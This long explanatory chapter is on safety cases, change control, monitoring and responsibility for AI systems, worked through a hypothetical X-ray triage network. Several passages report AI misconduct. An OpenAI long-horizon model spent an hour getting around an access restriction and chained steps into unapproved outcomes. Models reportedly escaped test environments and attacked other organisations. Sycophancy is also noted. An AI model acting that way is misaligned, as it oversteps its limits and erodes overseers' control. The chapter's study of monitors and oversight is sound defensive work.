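After the rollback, OpenAI began treating problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and it committed to blocking on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing and introduce an optional early test phase for some launches. OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement how strong a qualitative signal has to be to block a launch. One workable rule would be to delay the launch while someone designs a test for the concern. Waiting a few days to test for sycophancy would have done little harm compared with exposing ChatGPT's users to it.

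### Who may block and who may overrule

Breast screening has long had a procedure for settling disagreements. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how many programmes use two independent radiologists and, where necessary, a consensus conference or an arbitrator. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, software acted as an additional reader. An examination with a high enough software score went to the conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement suits safety assurance too, because the tool can make people discuss a case but they still make the decision.

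In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). The Chinese journalist 卜 describes the review procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone other than the author of the safety case writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

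Giving each leader a veto catches more problems but also stops more safe work. Suppose each of three leaders, judging independently, would object to 60% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones.

| Objections needed to block | Dangerous runs blocked | Safe runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 94% | 27% |
| Two of three | 65% | 3% |
| All three | 22% | 0.1% |

Letting any one leader veto makes sense when a pause does much less harm than an accident. The 94% is probably too high, however, because all three leaders read the same safety case and may miss the same problems. Each may also read less carefully, knowing that two others can object.

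The person who can overrule an objection should not be the one who most needs the release to go ahead. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives about security months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. If a written reply had been required, someone would at least have had to answer the warning on its merits. Under OpenAI's 2026 guidelines, the senior leaders in charge of a run are also held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take objections seriously, but perhaps also to play down problems.

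An organisation needs a default for disagreements that inconclusive evidence cannot settle. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company has treated models as having crossed a dangerous capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The burden of proof then falls on those who want to proceed.

The framework also requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. A record of an overruled objection needs to include such conditions too, along with the objection in the objector's own words, the evidence on each side, the reply, and the name of the person who decided. For example, a manager in the X-ray network might release version 8 despite a radiologist's objection that it handles poorly exposed images badly. The record could state that approval for the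 release ends if version 8 fails to flag more than two poorly exposed images with cancer in a month. The radiologist would then know what to count, and the manager could not change the criterion after seeing the results.

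## Keeping an assessment valid when the system changes

A condition that ends an approval is useful only if people can tell when the approved system has become a different one. This was seldom difficult in aerospace, rail and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that once engineers in these fields have validated a system against fixed requirements, its safety case stays largely settled until the next design change or certification cycle. AI systems change more often and less visibly. Fine-tuning can alter a model's risks, and developers discover some of its abilities only after training. A company that builds on another firm's language model may receive an update without notice.

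Systems that keep learning from live data are the hardest to assess, because assessors would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, describes this as probably infeasible in most cases and mainly considers models that stop learning before deployment. The X-ray model falls between the two, because it stays fixed for three months and then the supplier replaces it with a retrained version.

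### What expires, and who can notice

Some changes are deliberate. Others are drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, surroundings or behaviour that can make old evidence invalid. The X-ray network could face five kinds of change:

| Change | Example | Evidence that expires | Who can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Version 8 replaces version 7 | Test results for version 7 | The supplier; the hospitals, if the supplier tells them |
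| Changed inputs | A hospital buys new scanners | The claim that live images resemble the test images | Radiographers; a monitor on image properties |
| New use | A hospital starts sorting X-rays from its emergency department | Results measured on GP referrals | The department head; perhaps no software |
| Changed user habits | Radiologists spend less time on unflagged images | Evidence about how accurately people read alongside the model | Someone who observes the work or studies reading times |
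| Updated checking tool | A new version of the check that compares reports with images | The check's measured sensitivity and false-alarm rate | Whoever maintains the check |

Retraining is the easiest change to notice because it has a date and a version number. If the supplier might not announce it, the network can run the same few hundred stored images through the model every night. A fixed model of this kind should give them the same scores each time, so a different score shows that something has changed.

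It is harder for software to detect that a system is being put to a new use. A monitor may not flag emergency X-rays as unusual, although the patients are sicker and none of the tests covered them. The engineers who extended an underwater vehicle's autonomy without repeating its tests overlooked a similar change.

People's habits can change while the software stays the same. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, expect some of a safety case's assumptions about users to fail during operation. They propose a process for examining whether a design helps people anticipate and control the automation in a range of scenarios. A team can repeat it on a schedule and whenever something suggests that the earlier answers no longer hold. In the X-ray network, one such sign would be radiologists spending less time on unflagged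 images. The timestamps couldn't show whether the radiologists had become careless or just quicker, so someone would have to investigate.

### One update, step by step

A version log can automatically detect the change to version 8. The network then has to find the claims that depend on the old version, renew their evidence, decide which results need a person's judgement, and record a new approval.

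Finding the affected claims by hand is slow. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey by Cârlan and Gallina, who found that engineers still maintain safety cases largely by hand and tend to overestimate how much of a case a change affects. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it gives reviewers unnecessary work.

Software can trace the claims if it has a machine-readable record of what each one depends on. Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues wrote such a record for an automated valet parking system in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024). The driver leaves the car at a drop-off point, and the car plans a path to a free space and parks itself, braking if it detects an obstacle. The main safety requirement is that the car must not collide with a pedestrian while moving.

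The team wrote the safety argument as rules in Datalog, a logic programming language. Under the top rule, roughly, the system is safe if its requirements are valid, its components are safe and the system as a whole passes its tests. The Evidential Tool Bus, a program that connects engineering tools, works through the rules and calls the tool that each step needs. It returns either a complete set of supported claims or the step that failed.

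If an engineer edits a requirement, the Tool Bus always reruns the goals that use the requirements directly. These include validating the requirements and translating them into formal specifications. Other goals, such as safe perception, path planning and steering, depend on the requirements only through those specifications. The Tool Bus may skip these goals if the specifications don't change. A change of wording might therefore need only a few quick checks instead of new simulations.

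This saving is only as reliable as the rules, which people still write and validate by hand. If nobody recorded that a claim depends on the layout of the car park, the claim will still be treated as valid when the layout changes. Sorokin and colleagues also didn't establish how likely their testing tool was to find every dangerous scenario, so the original results may be weak evidence even if the Tool Bus can identify which ones are out of date.

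*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) also automates the renewal of evidence. Its tool links the claims in an underwater vehicle's assurance case to the spreadsheets, diagrams and proofs behind them, and engineers attach a small test to each link. One test reads a spreadsheet of component failures and calculates how well the design protects against single faults. If an engineer changes a failure rate and the result falls to 90% or below, the tool marks the evidence as failed. Another link leads to a proof that the vehicle's control logic can't get stuck, and the tool reports an error if a change to the logic breaks the proof.

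In a small comparison, three engineers each worked on the same power supply using a different method. The engineer working by hand took 505 minutes, and the one using the ACCESS tool took 87. Most of the difference came from checking the engineering files and evaluating the case, which took 380 minutes by hand and four with the tool. Because only one engineer used each method, some of the difference could be due to the person, but a gap of that size is plausible for repeatable checks.

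ACCESS can also evaluate parts of the case while the vehicle is running. In a simulation, it checked every 50 milliseconds that the obstacle sensor's readings were within a valid range. It only reports whether the case still holds and never takes control of the vehicle. A range check catches out-of-range readings, but not a plausible reading that places an obstacle much farther away than it is.

Abeywickrama and colleagues propose classifying each claim affected by a change as valid, invalid or uncertain. For invalid or uncertain claims, the assessment team plans new evidence from proof, simulation or manual review, and ranks the work by cost and importance to safety. People review high-stakes claims, and software can renew low-impact ones.

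For version 8, software could rerun the test on stored cancers and use the queue's timestamps to renew the claim about reporting times. A radiologist should look again if the sensitivity is close to 95%, or if the new version catches a different set of cancers but has the same overall score. The clinical safety officer would then approve version 8 by name and record the results, the reasons and the events that would end the approval. The record should also list the claims that nobody rechecked, or the next reviewer may assume that someone did.

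### A loss that the number of flags hides

The network also updates the automated check that compares radiologists' reports with their X-rays. Suppose that an update reduces its sensitivity from 95% to 80% and leaves its false-alarm rate at 2%. With 10 wrong readings among 10,000 each week, the numbers are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings flagged | 9.5 | 8 |
| Sound readings flagged | 199.8 | 199.8 |
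| Total flags | 209.3 | 207.8 |
| Wrong readings missed | 0.5 | 2 |

Misses have quadrupled, but flags have dropped by less than 1%. The weekly total of flags varies by about 14 in either direction by chance alone. An analyst would need about ten years of weekly totals to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

The number of errors that reviewers confirm is more informative. It falls from 7.6 to 6.4 a week if they recognise 80% of the flagged errors. Detecting this fall to the same standard would still take about 31 weeks, and the fall could equally mean that radiologists were making fewer mistakes. Sampling unflagged readings would avoid that ambiguity, but ruling out the new miss rate of one in 4,900 would require about 14,700 sampled readings, all of them correct. Reviewing these at six minutes each would take 1,470 hours.

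It is much quicker to test the update, before it goes live, on stored readings that people already know to be wrong. Out of 100 such readings, the old check would miss about five and the new one about 20. The network could reject any update that misses 11 or more. This rule would wrongly reject about one in 90 updates that still catch 95% of wrong readings, and would accept fewer than one in 150 that catch only 80%.

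The network could also run the old and new checks side by side for a few weeks and have radiologists read only the cases where the checks disagree. If the old check catches everything the new one does, those cases would include one or two real errors a week. Neither method would reveal a kind of error that both checks miss and the stored set doesn't contain. To find such errors, the network still needs records of later diagnoses.

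### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, makes such measurements a formal part of the assurance case. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a safety claim. If the threshold is breached, the claim is in doubt. An ordinary performance figure, such as the average time to a report, becomes an SPI only when it has a threshold and a link to a safety claim.

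UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm or failures that have already happened, from leading ones, which give earlier warning. For a driverless car, accidents are a lagging indicator and uncertain identifications of objects are a leading one. In the X-ray network, the number of cancers later found to have been visible on the original X-ray is a lagging indicator, and the share of known errors that the check catches is a leading one. The weekly number of flags would be a poor indicator of the check's sensitivity, because sensitivity can fall a long way while the number of flags stays within any reasonable threshold.

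Indicators can fail too. If the job that runs the daily test crashes, a dashboard may keep showing the last good result. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", monitors that check whether the indicators still work, and treat them as possible defeaters of the safety case.

### Updating confidence from operating data

A breached threshold shows that something may be wrong, but most indicators stay within their thresholds most of the time. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* describes a way to use both good and bad results. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into three parts that add up to 1. Belief, *b*, is the weight of evidence that the claim is true, disbelief, *d*, is the weight of evidence that it is false, and uncertainty, *u*, is the weight that the evidence hasn't yet assigned to either. With *r* observations in favour,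 *s* against and a total *n* = *r* + *s* + *W*,

*b* = *r*/*n*, *d* = *s*/*n*, *u* = *W*/*n*,

where *W*, usually 2, controls how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. The researchers studied software that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In tests before deployment, it detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then increased the uncertainty by hand, because they weren't sure how good the test data were.

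In operation, the indicator also gets an opinion, based on a short window of results. The new opinion about the claim is

*ω*′ = ¬*ω*ₛ ⊠ (*ω* ⊕ *ω*ₛ),

where *ω* is the old opinion about the claim and *ω*ₛ is the opinion about the indicator. The symbol ⊕ combines the two bodies of evidence, which here amounts to adding their counts. The symbol ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, so that belief in the indicator's failure can count against the claim. Finally, ⊠ applies a penalty by moving some of the claim's belief to disbelief, leaving uncertainty unchanged. The more strongly the window suggests that the indicator has failed, the more belief moves.

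Suppose the X-ray network tests its check on 20 known errors every day, and a day counts as bad if the check misses more than three. A bad day comes about once every two months if the check's sensitivity is 95%, but about six days in ten are bad if it is 80%. The network starts with 38 good days and two bad ones, then adds ten more days.

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new window | 0.905 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
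| After ten good days | 0.923 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| After four good days and six bad, before the penalty | 0.808 | 0.154 | 0.038 |
| The same, after the penalty | 0.404 | 0.558 | 0.038 |

Ten good days raise belief slightly and bring no penalty. If six of the ten days are bad, disbelief in the indicator is 6/(10 + 2), or 0.5. If the penalty applies the same fraction to the claim's belief of 0.808, half of that belief becomes disbelief. Uncertainty falls by the same amount in both cases because bad days count as evidence too.

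The penalty makes the method respond quickly but makes the result harder to interpret. Even if a check still catches 95% of errors, about one in seven ten-day windows will include at least one bad day. A single bad day would lower belief from 0.905 to 0.829, whereas adding up the counts would leave it at 0.904. The researchers chose this sensitivity deliberately and say that the rule departs from ordinary Bayesian updating. The resulting number is more suitable as a trigger for investigation than as a probability in a safety argument.

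The starting evidence matters even more. If the first 40 days were recorded before the check was updated, they are evidence about different software. Starting afresh would put uncertainty at 1, and the four good days and six bad ones would give a belief of 0.333 before any penalty. Keeping the old counts more than doubles that belief. The researchers suggest raising uncertainty as evidence ages, and a new version is an even stronger reason to raise it.

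The method was tested only in a driving simulator, where belief dropped as soon as the software began to miss cones and then recovered slowly. Every cone's position was known in the simulator, but on a real road someone would need another way to find out what the software had missed. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent. Ten days of tests drawn from the same small library of known errors would break that assumption, because the same readings would recur and make the calculated uncertainty too low.

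### Approving changes in advance

A full regulatory review of every retraining would be slow and expensive. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, this burden often leads manufacturers in the EU to sell a model that never changes, even as patients and equipment do. The US allows an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the regulator approves a range of changes and their tests before the manufacturer makes them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, sets out three parts:

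- a description of the planned changes, including the performance expected after each one
- a protocol for making and testing them, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make any change the plan describes, provided it follows the protocol and documents the result. If a retrained model fails an acceptance criterion, or the manufacturer can't follow the protocol, the change has deviated from the plan and probably needs a new submission. The guidance covers both automatic updates and those that involve people. It also recommends telling users that the device has a plan and how the updates affect its performance.

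Like tool qualification, this avoids repeated reviews. It also makes it harder to adjust the standard after seeing the result. The X-ray supplier's plan might require the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity on the Manchester test set to be at least 95%. An update could then miss no more than 50 of the 1,282 cancers. Version 7 missed 53, so it would have failed, and the supplier would have had to deal with the failure before anyone was waiting for a release.

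Fibresolve, a product that helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has been updated under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The manufacturer used each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. Before deployment, it also had to show that the new version was not inferior to the old one in subgroups of patients.

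A plan can cover only the changes that a manufacturer foresees when it applies for approval, which may exclude many useful changes to novel AI devices. The exception for predefined changes in the EU AI Act's rules on "substantial modification" has the same limit. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* criticises this exception for not stating how much detail a manufacturer must give. Approving a retraining plan also doesn't protect against changes that the manufacturer doesn't make, such as a hospital's new use for the product or a radiologist's new habits.

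### Matching reviews to the speed of change

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors with access to confidential information assess the leading AI companies. They warn that parts of an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose a schedule of reviews that would cover unplanned changes.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine a company's governance, safety culture and other slow-changing features once or twice a year. A new release, a training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitors would continuously watch what changes fastest, such as the deployed model's behaviour, its settings and how people use it. They add that the schedule should also account for risk, since a slow change can still be dangerous.

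Each certificate would state the conditions of the assessment, including the model version and safety settings, and define which changes are large enough to require another one. When such a change occurs, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until auditors review it. Certificates could also have an expiry date.

An expiry date on an approval limits the harm when monitors measure the wrong quantity. The faulty update to the X-ray check adds 1.5 missed errors a week. If approval lapses after 13 weeks and renewal requires a test on known errors, the network would miss about 20 extra errors before finding the fault. With annual renewal, it could miss 78. If renewal depended only on the number of flags, the fault could continue indefinitely.

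The hardest part is deciding which changes count as large. Companies update AI systems far more often than manufacturers update most regulated products, and a system's behaviour may shift gradually. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger a new assessment, and they say auditors shouldn't overreact to small changes. If every minor update suspended a certificate, companies would have a strong reason to argue that their updates didn't count.

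### A model that outlasted its tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a new ability can make old tests inadequate even if the model passes them. In July, the company reported on an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't captured.

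Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when their environment's limits blocked them. The new model often kept trying, and in one case it spent an hour finding a way around a restriction on outside access. It also took sequences of steps that could each look acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. Safeguards that check one action at a time and tests designed for shorter tasks were poorly suited to this behaviour.

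After pausing access to the model, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new evaluations and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows an entire task and can pause it for a user to inspect. To test these safeguards, the company recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and by the time of the report several weeks had passed without any serious circumvention.

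The replay is reasonable evidence that OpenAI reduced the problems it already knew about. But the company gave no figures, and it noted that a replayed model doesn't always attempt the same actions, so some situations may have gone better by chance. Evaluations built from past incidents also can't show how the model will behave when it finds a new way to get around a limit. OpenAI likewise concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and it relies on limited deployment, monitoring and the ability to pause. That approach worked here because few people had access and someone was watching. It would be much riskier where a failure could do serious harm the first time it happens.

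### How updates mislead reviewers

Comparing each version only with the one before can hide a gradual decline. If each quarterly update is allowed to be up to one percentage point less sensitive than the last, eight updates could all pass while reducing sensitivity from 95% to 87%. Fibresolve's plan avoids this by also requiring each update to meet the original targets. US law has a related safeguard. To seek clearance for a device on the basis that it is equivalent to an existing one with a change plan, a manufacturer must compare it with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan.

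A baseline can also be too old. Versions 8, 9 and 10 may keep scoring well on the 1,282 Manchester X-rays long after the hospitals have replaced the scanners that took them. The network needs to keep the old images to compare versions and add recent ones to represent its current patients. It should report the two results separately, because an average could hide worse performance on the newer images.

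Updating the system and its check together can hide two faults, because their effects on the number of flagged readings can cancel out. Suppose that version 8 makes radiologists less careful with unflagged images, so wrong readings rise from 10 to 12 a week. On the same day, the network installs the check whose sensitivity has fallen from 95% to 80%. The check now flags 9.6 wrong readings a week instead of 9.5, and 209.4 readings in total instead of 209.3. The reviewers' queue looks normal, but the check misses 2.4 wrong readings a week instead of 0.5.

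The network could avoid this by changing the system and the check one at a time. If it kept the old check for the first few weeks of version 8, the check would flag 11.4 wrong readings a week, and the increase would eventually show. Engineers may also rewrite a test because the new version fails it. Sometimes the test is out of date, but someone other than the engineer who changed the system should review the failed result and decide whether it is.

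A run of good updates can make reviewers too trusting. Even if 22% of updates were bad, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing 12 good ones in a row, which is three years of quarterly releases. The record is even weaker evidence if the next update differs in kind from the earlier ones, as OpenAI's long-running model did. A reviewer who knew only that earlier models had stopped when blocked would have had little reason to expect this one to keep going.

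Before they see the previous approval or the new test results, reviewers could write down what an update might have made worse. An organisation could also occasionally submit a deliberately faulty version for review, kept out of live use, to see whether anyone rejects it. As with planted flaws in safety cases, reviewers may improve mainly at finding the kinds of fault they practise on, so the faults would have to vary.

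## Who is responsible for the result

Suppose version 8 of the X-ray model has a serious fault and every check passes it. The supplier tests the new version with a tool bought from another company. The tool can't open 40 of the test images, all from a new type of scanner, and records them as passes. The hospital network's clinical safety officer sees a report with no failures and approves the release. Weeks later, version 8 fails to flag a tumour in an X-ray from one of these scanners. The image waits three weeks in the ordinary queue, and by the time treatment starts, the cancer has spread.

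Doing a task, answering for it and being legally liable for the outcome can fall to three different parties. The tool did the checking, but it can't justify what it did. The clinical safety officer has to answer for the approval by giving reasons for it and accepting criticism if they were poor. The patient may be able to claim compensation from the supplier or the hospital, regardless of who ran the test or signed the form.

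### Four meanings of "responsible"

*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) separates four meanings of "responsibility". In the causal sense, someone is responsible for an outcome if they were one of its causes, meaning a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce it. In the X-ray case, the set includes the fault in version 8, the tool's false passes and the officer's approval. Each is a cause, but that alone doesn't show that the officer did anything wrong.

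Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a job. Legal liability exposes a person or company to punishment or a claim for compensation. Someone is morally responsible for an outcome only if they caused it, could have acted otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. They deserve blame only if they also fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care.

On this account, an AI system can cause an outcome and be assigned tasks, but it can't have duties or bear liability or blame, because it isn't a legal person and can't choose to act differently. An inquiry that finds the tool passed something therefore also has to examine the people and institutions behind the tool.

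Porter and colleagues also ask whether a role was fair. It should be clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. In their hypothetical example, a crewless ship loses its link to the operator on shore and switches to autonomous mode. Salt on its poorly maintained cameras prevents it from identifying another vessel in time, and the two collide. The operator is responsible for steering the ship clear but cannot send it commands, so blaming them for failing to do so would be unjust.

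For the imaginary hospital network in England, the responsibilities might look like this. A court would also look at the contracts and the facts.

| Party | What it does | What it answers for | Legal position after the missed cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (the X-ray supplier) | Trains and tests version 8; writes the safety case | Relying on a test tool whose output nobody checked | Possible claims for negligence or a defective product |
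| Hospital | Decides to use version 8; manages scanners and staff | Whether version 8 suits its own scanners and patients | Possible negligence claim, including for its employees' mistakes |
| Tool supplier | Sells and maintains the test tool | Stating how the tool treats images it can't open | Possible contract claim by the developer; a patient's claim would be harder |
| Reviewer (the clinical safety officer) | Reads the evidence and approves the release | Asking what a competent reviewer would have asked | The employer usually pays; a professional regulator may investigate |
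| Independent assessor | Judges the safety case from outside | The scope and honesty of the opinion | Possible contract claim by whoever commissioned the review |
| Regulator | Sets rules, authorises products and investigates incidents | Whether the rules were adequate and enforced | Seldom liable to patients; may have to answer to Parliament or an inquiry |

To win a negligence claim, the patient would have to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused a harm that the duty was meant to prevent. Causation could be the hardest to prove. In the randomised trial at five NHS trusts, sorting X-rays sped up reports but did not shorten the wait for a CT scan. If the same were true here, the supplier could argue that an earlier report would not have led to earlier treatment. It might then escape liability even if it deserved much of the blame.

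### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term "moral crumple zone" compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming them protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

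One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing into the system. No instrument directly showed the level of cooling water, so the operators inferred it from a tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known about the clogged filters that started the accident. Journalists nonetheless focused on human error, by which they meant the operators' errors and not the designers'.

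On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but didn't identify her as a pedestrian, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). It hit her at 39 mph. At that speed, a car covers nearly 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. Uber's software disabled the modified Volvo's own automatic braking whenever the software was in control.

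The safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its safety drivers ineffectively and done too little about their tendency to become complacent. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

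Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent but object to her alone carrying criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures.

The Tempe crash therefore only partly fits Elish's idea. The driver had a brake pedal and probably enough time to use it, so she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. But her job was to watch a car that nearly always drove itself, and people are bad at watching for rare events. Uber chose to rely on a person to monitor the car and to disable a system that might have braked. The driver deserved some of the blame, but it was unfair that only she faced punishment.

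Elish acknowledges that operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, while the screen indicated to technicians that no dose had been delivered. Patients sued the manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to examine the system.

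Missed cancers usually come to light slowly, but that may not protect clinicians. Porter and colleagues warn that a clinician who follows a wrong AI recommendation can become a "liability sink", partly because the nearest person is often the easiest to sue. They cite a proposal that health services should use only tools that present information without making recommendations until product liability law has been revised. This would rule out some useful tools, and information can mislead too, as the mammography experiments suggest.

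The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive changed the law to treat software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim without proving negligence. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it doesn't apply in England.

### Does human oversight legitimise bad tools?

Many policies respond to doubts about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to do the oversight expected of them. Green concluded that the policies therefore can give agencies false confidence in flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability by pointing to the person overseeing the algorithm.

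In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note the irony that organisations often adopt an AI system because they expect it to outperform human experts, and then ask those same experts to catch its mistakes. The overseers may also have too many cases to review, as Green pointed out in comments summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

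Green would shift the burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would need evidence that people can actually oversee it.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on oversight is mixed and that design affects the outcome. They cite work in which a machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine decides. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, and in some tasks this produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose any answer.

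Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose instead to spread oversight across several layers. For a tool that checks head scans for bleeding, a radiologist would correct individual results as they appear. Developers would watch for drift over many scans and retrain the model, and a compliance officer could order them to do so. The radiologist would no longer have to detect a pattern visible only in combined data. The paper presents a framework and worked examples but no trial showing that the layers reduce harm.

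These replies weaken Green's general claim that people can't do the job, but they don't answer the complaint about policies that assume people can. In a safety case, the claim that "a radiologist will catch the error" needs evidence like any other claim. The MASAI trial supplied such evidence for breast screening by testing the software and the readers together. Green's demand can therefore be met, though doing so this way is expensive, and planting known errors would be a cheaper test.

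### When a signature means something

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must be able to change what happens, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. The first three also make a person morally responsible, so on this view an overseer who can't prevent a harm shouldn't take the blame for it. Dull work can undermine the third condition, because almost anyone's mind would wander.

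Applied to the approval of version 8, these conditions become practical questions:

| Condition | Question about the clinical safety officer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop | Can the officer hold back version 8 without a manager's consent? | The hospital announced the release date before the review |
| Time | Can the officer read the evidence that matters? | One hour set aside for a 500-page safety case |
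| Information | Can the officer open the test log? | The report says only "all tests passed" |
| Competence | Would the officer see why 40 unreadable images matter? | The officer can't explain the decision without the supplier's summary |
| Independence from the builder | Does the officer gain from the release? | The supplier pays the officer's salary or bonus |

Reading 500 pages at two minutes a page would take almost 17 hours, so an officer with one hour could read 30. The officer's signature would still appear to cover all 500. A written Personal Understanding Statement would at least show which parts of the case the officer was relying on.

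Formal authority to block a release may not be enough. Habli and colleagues point out that people struggle to oversee an AI system if their organisation makes it unsafe for them to disagree with it. If an officer has never blocked a release, it may be because every release was good or because the officer has learned not to object.

Independence comes in degrees. The hospital's clinical safety officer is independent of the supplier but not of the hospital, which has already paid for the model. CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), a British government report, describes an accounting model in which assurance involves three parties: the one responsible for the product, the practitioner who examines it, and the user who relies on the result. An outside practitioner reduces the conflict of interest but may still depend on the builder for fees or access, as the evaluation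 group METR does with frontier AI models.

#### A choice with one option

An approval screen can also leave its user without a real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, of which an AI system offered a participant six, four, two or one. Participants could also reject every option, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

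People with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than those with two or more. They also felt that they knew less and had contributed less to it. They didn't hold the developer more responsible in turn. Among people with two, four or six options, the number of options made no significant difference to how responsible they felt.

Overseers with one option made the best decisions, as expected, because the AI had always left them the right one until the final emergency. Reducing six options to four or two brought no detectable improvement. In this experiment, the AI improved safety only when it left the overseer no choice. Faas and colleagues ask whether human oversight should be required at all in such a design, if the person adds little and bears the blame.

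The participants weren't trained drone operators, and nobody could get hurt. Feeling responsible is also different from being responsible, and the mixed evidence on accountability among pilots suggests that the feeling may not make people more careful. But the experiment is a good reason not to treat a click on "Approve" as proof of judgement when the only alternative is a button that nobody expects anyone to press.

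### How the law divides the duties

| Law or standard | Duties of the builder | Duties of the user or overseer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Design for effective human oversight; monitor performance after sale; report serious incidents | Assign competent, trained people with authority to act; watch for problems and report them | Duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
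| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | An authorised company answers for how the car drives itself | The person in the driving seat must take over when the car gives due warning | Law since May 2024; the government planned full operation for the second half of 2027 |
| NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Appoint a clinical safety officer; write a safety case | The hospital appoints its own officer and assesses local risks | In force, with a national review under way |

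#### The EU AI Act

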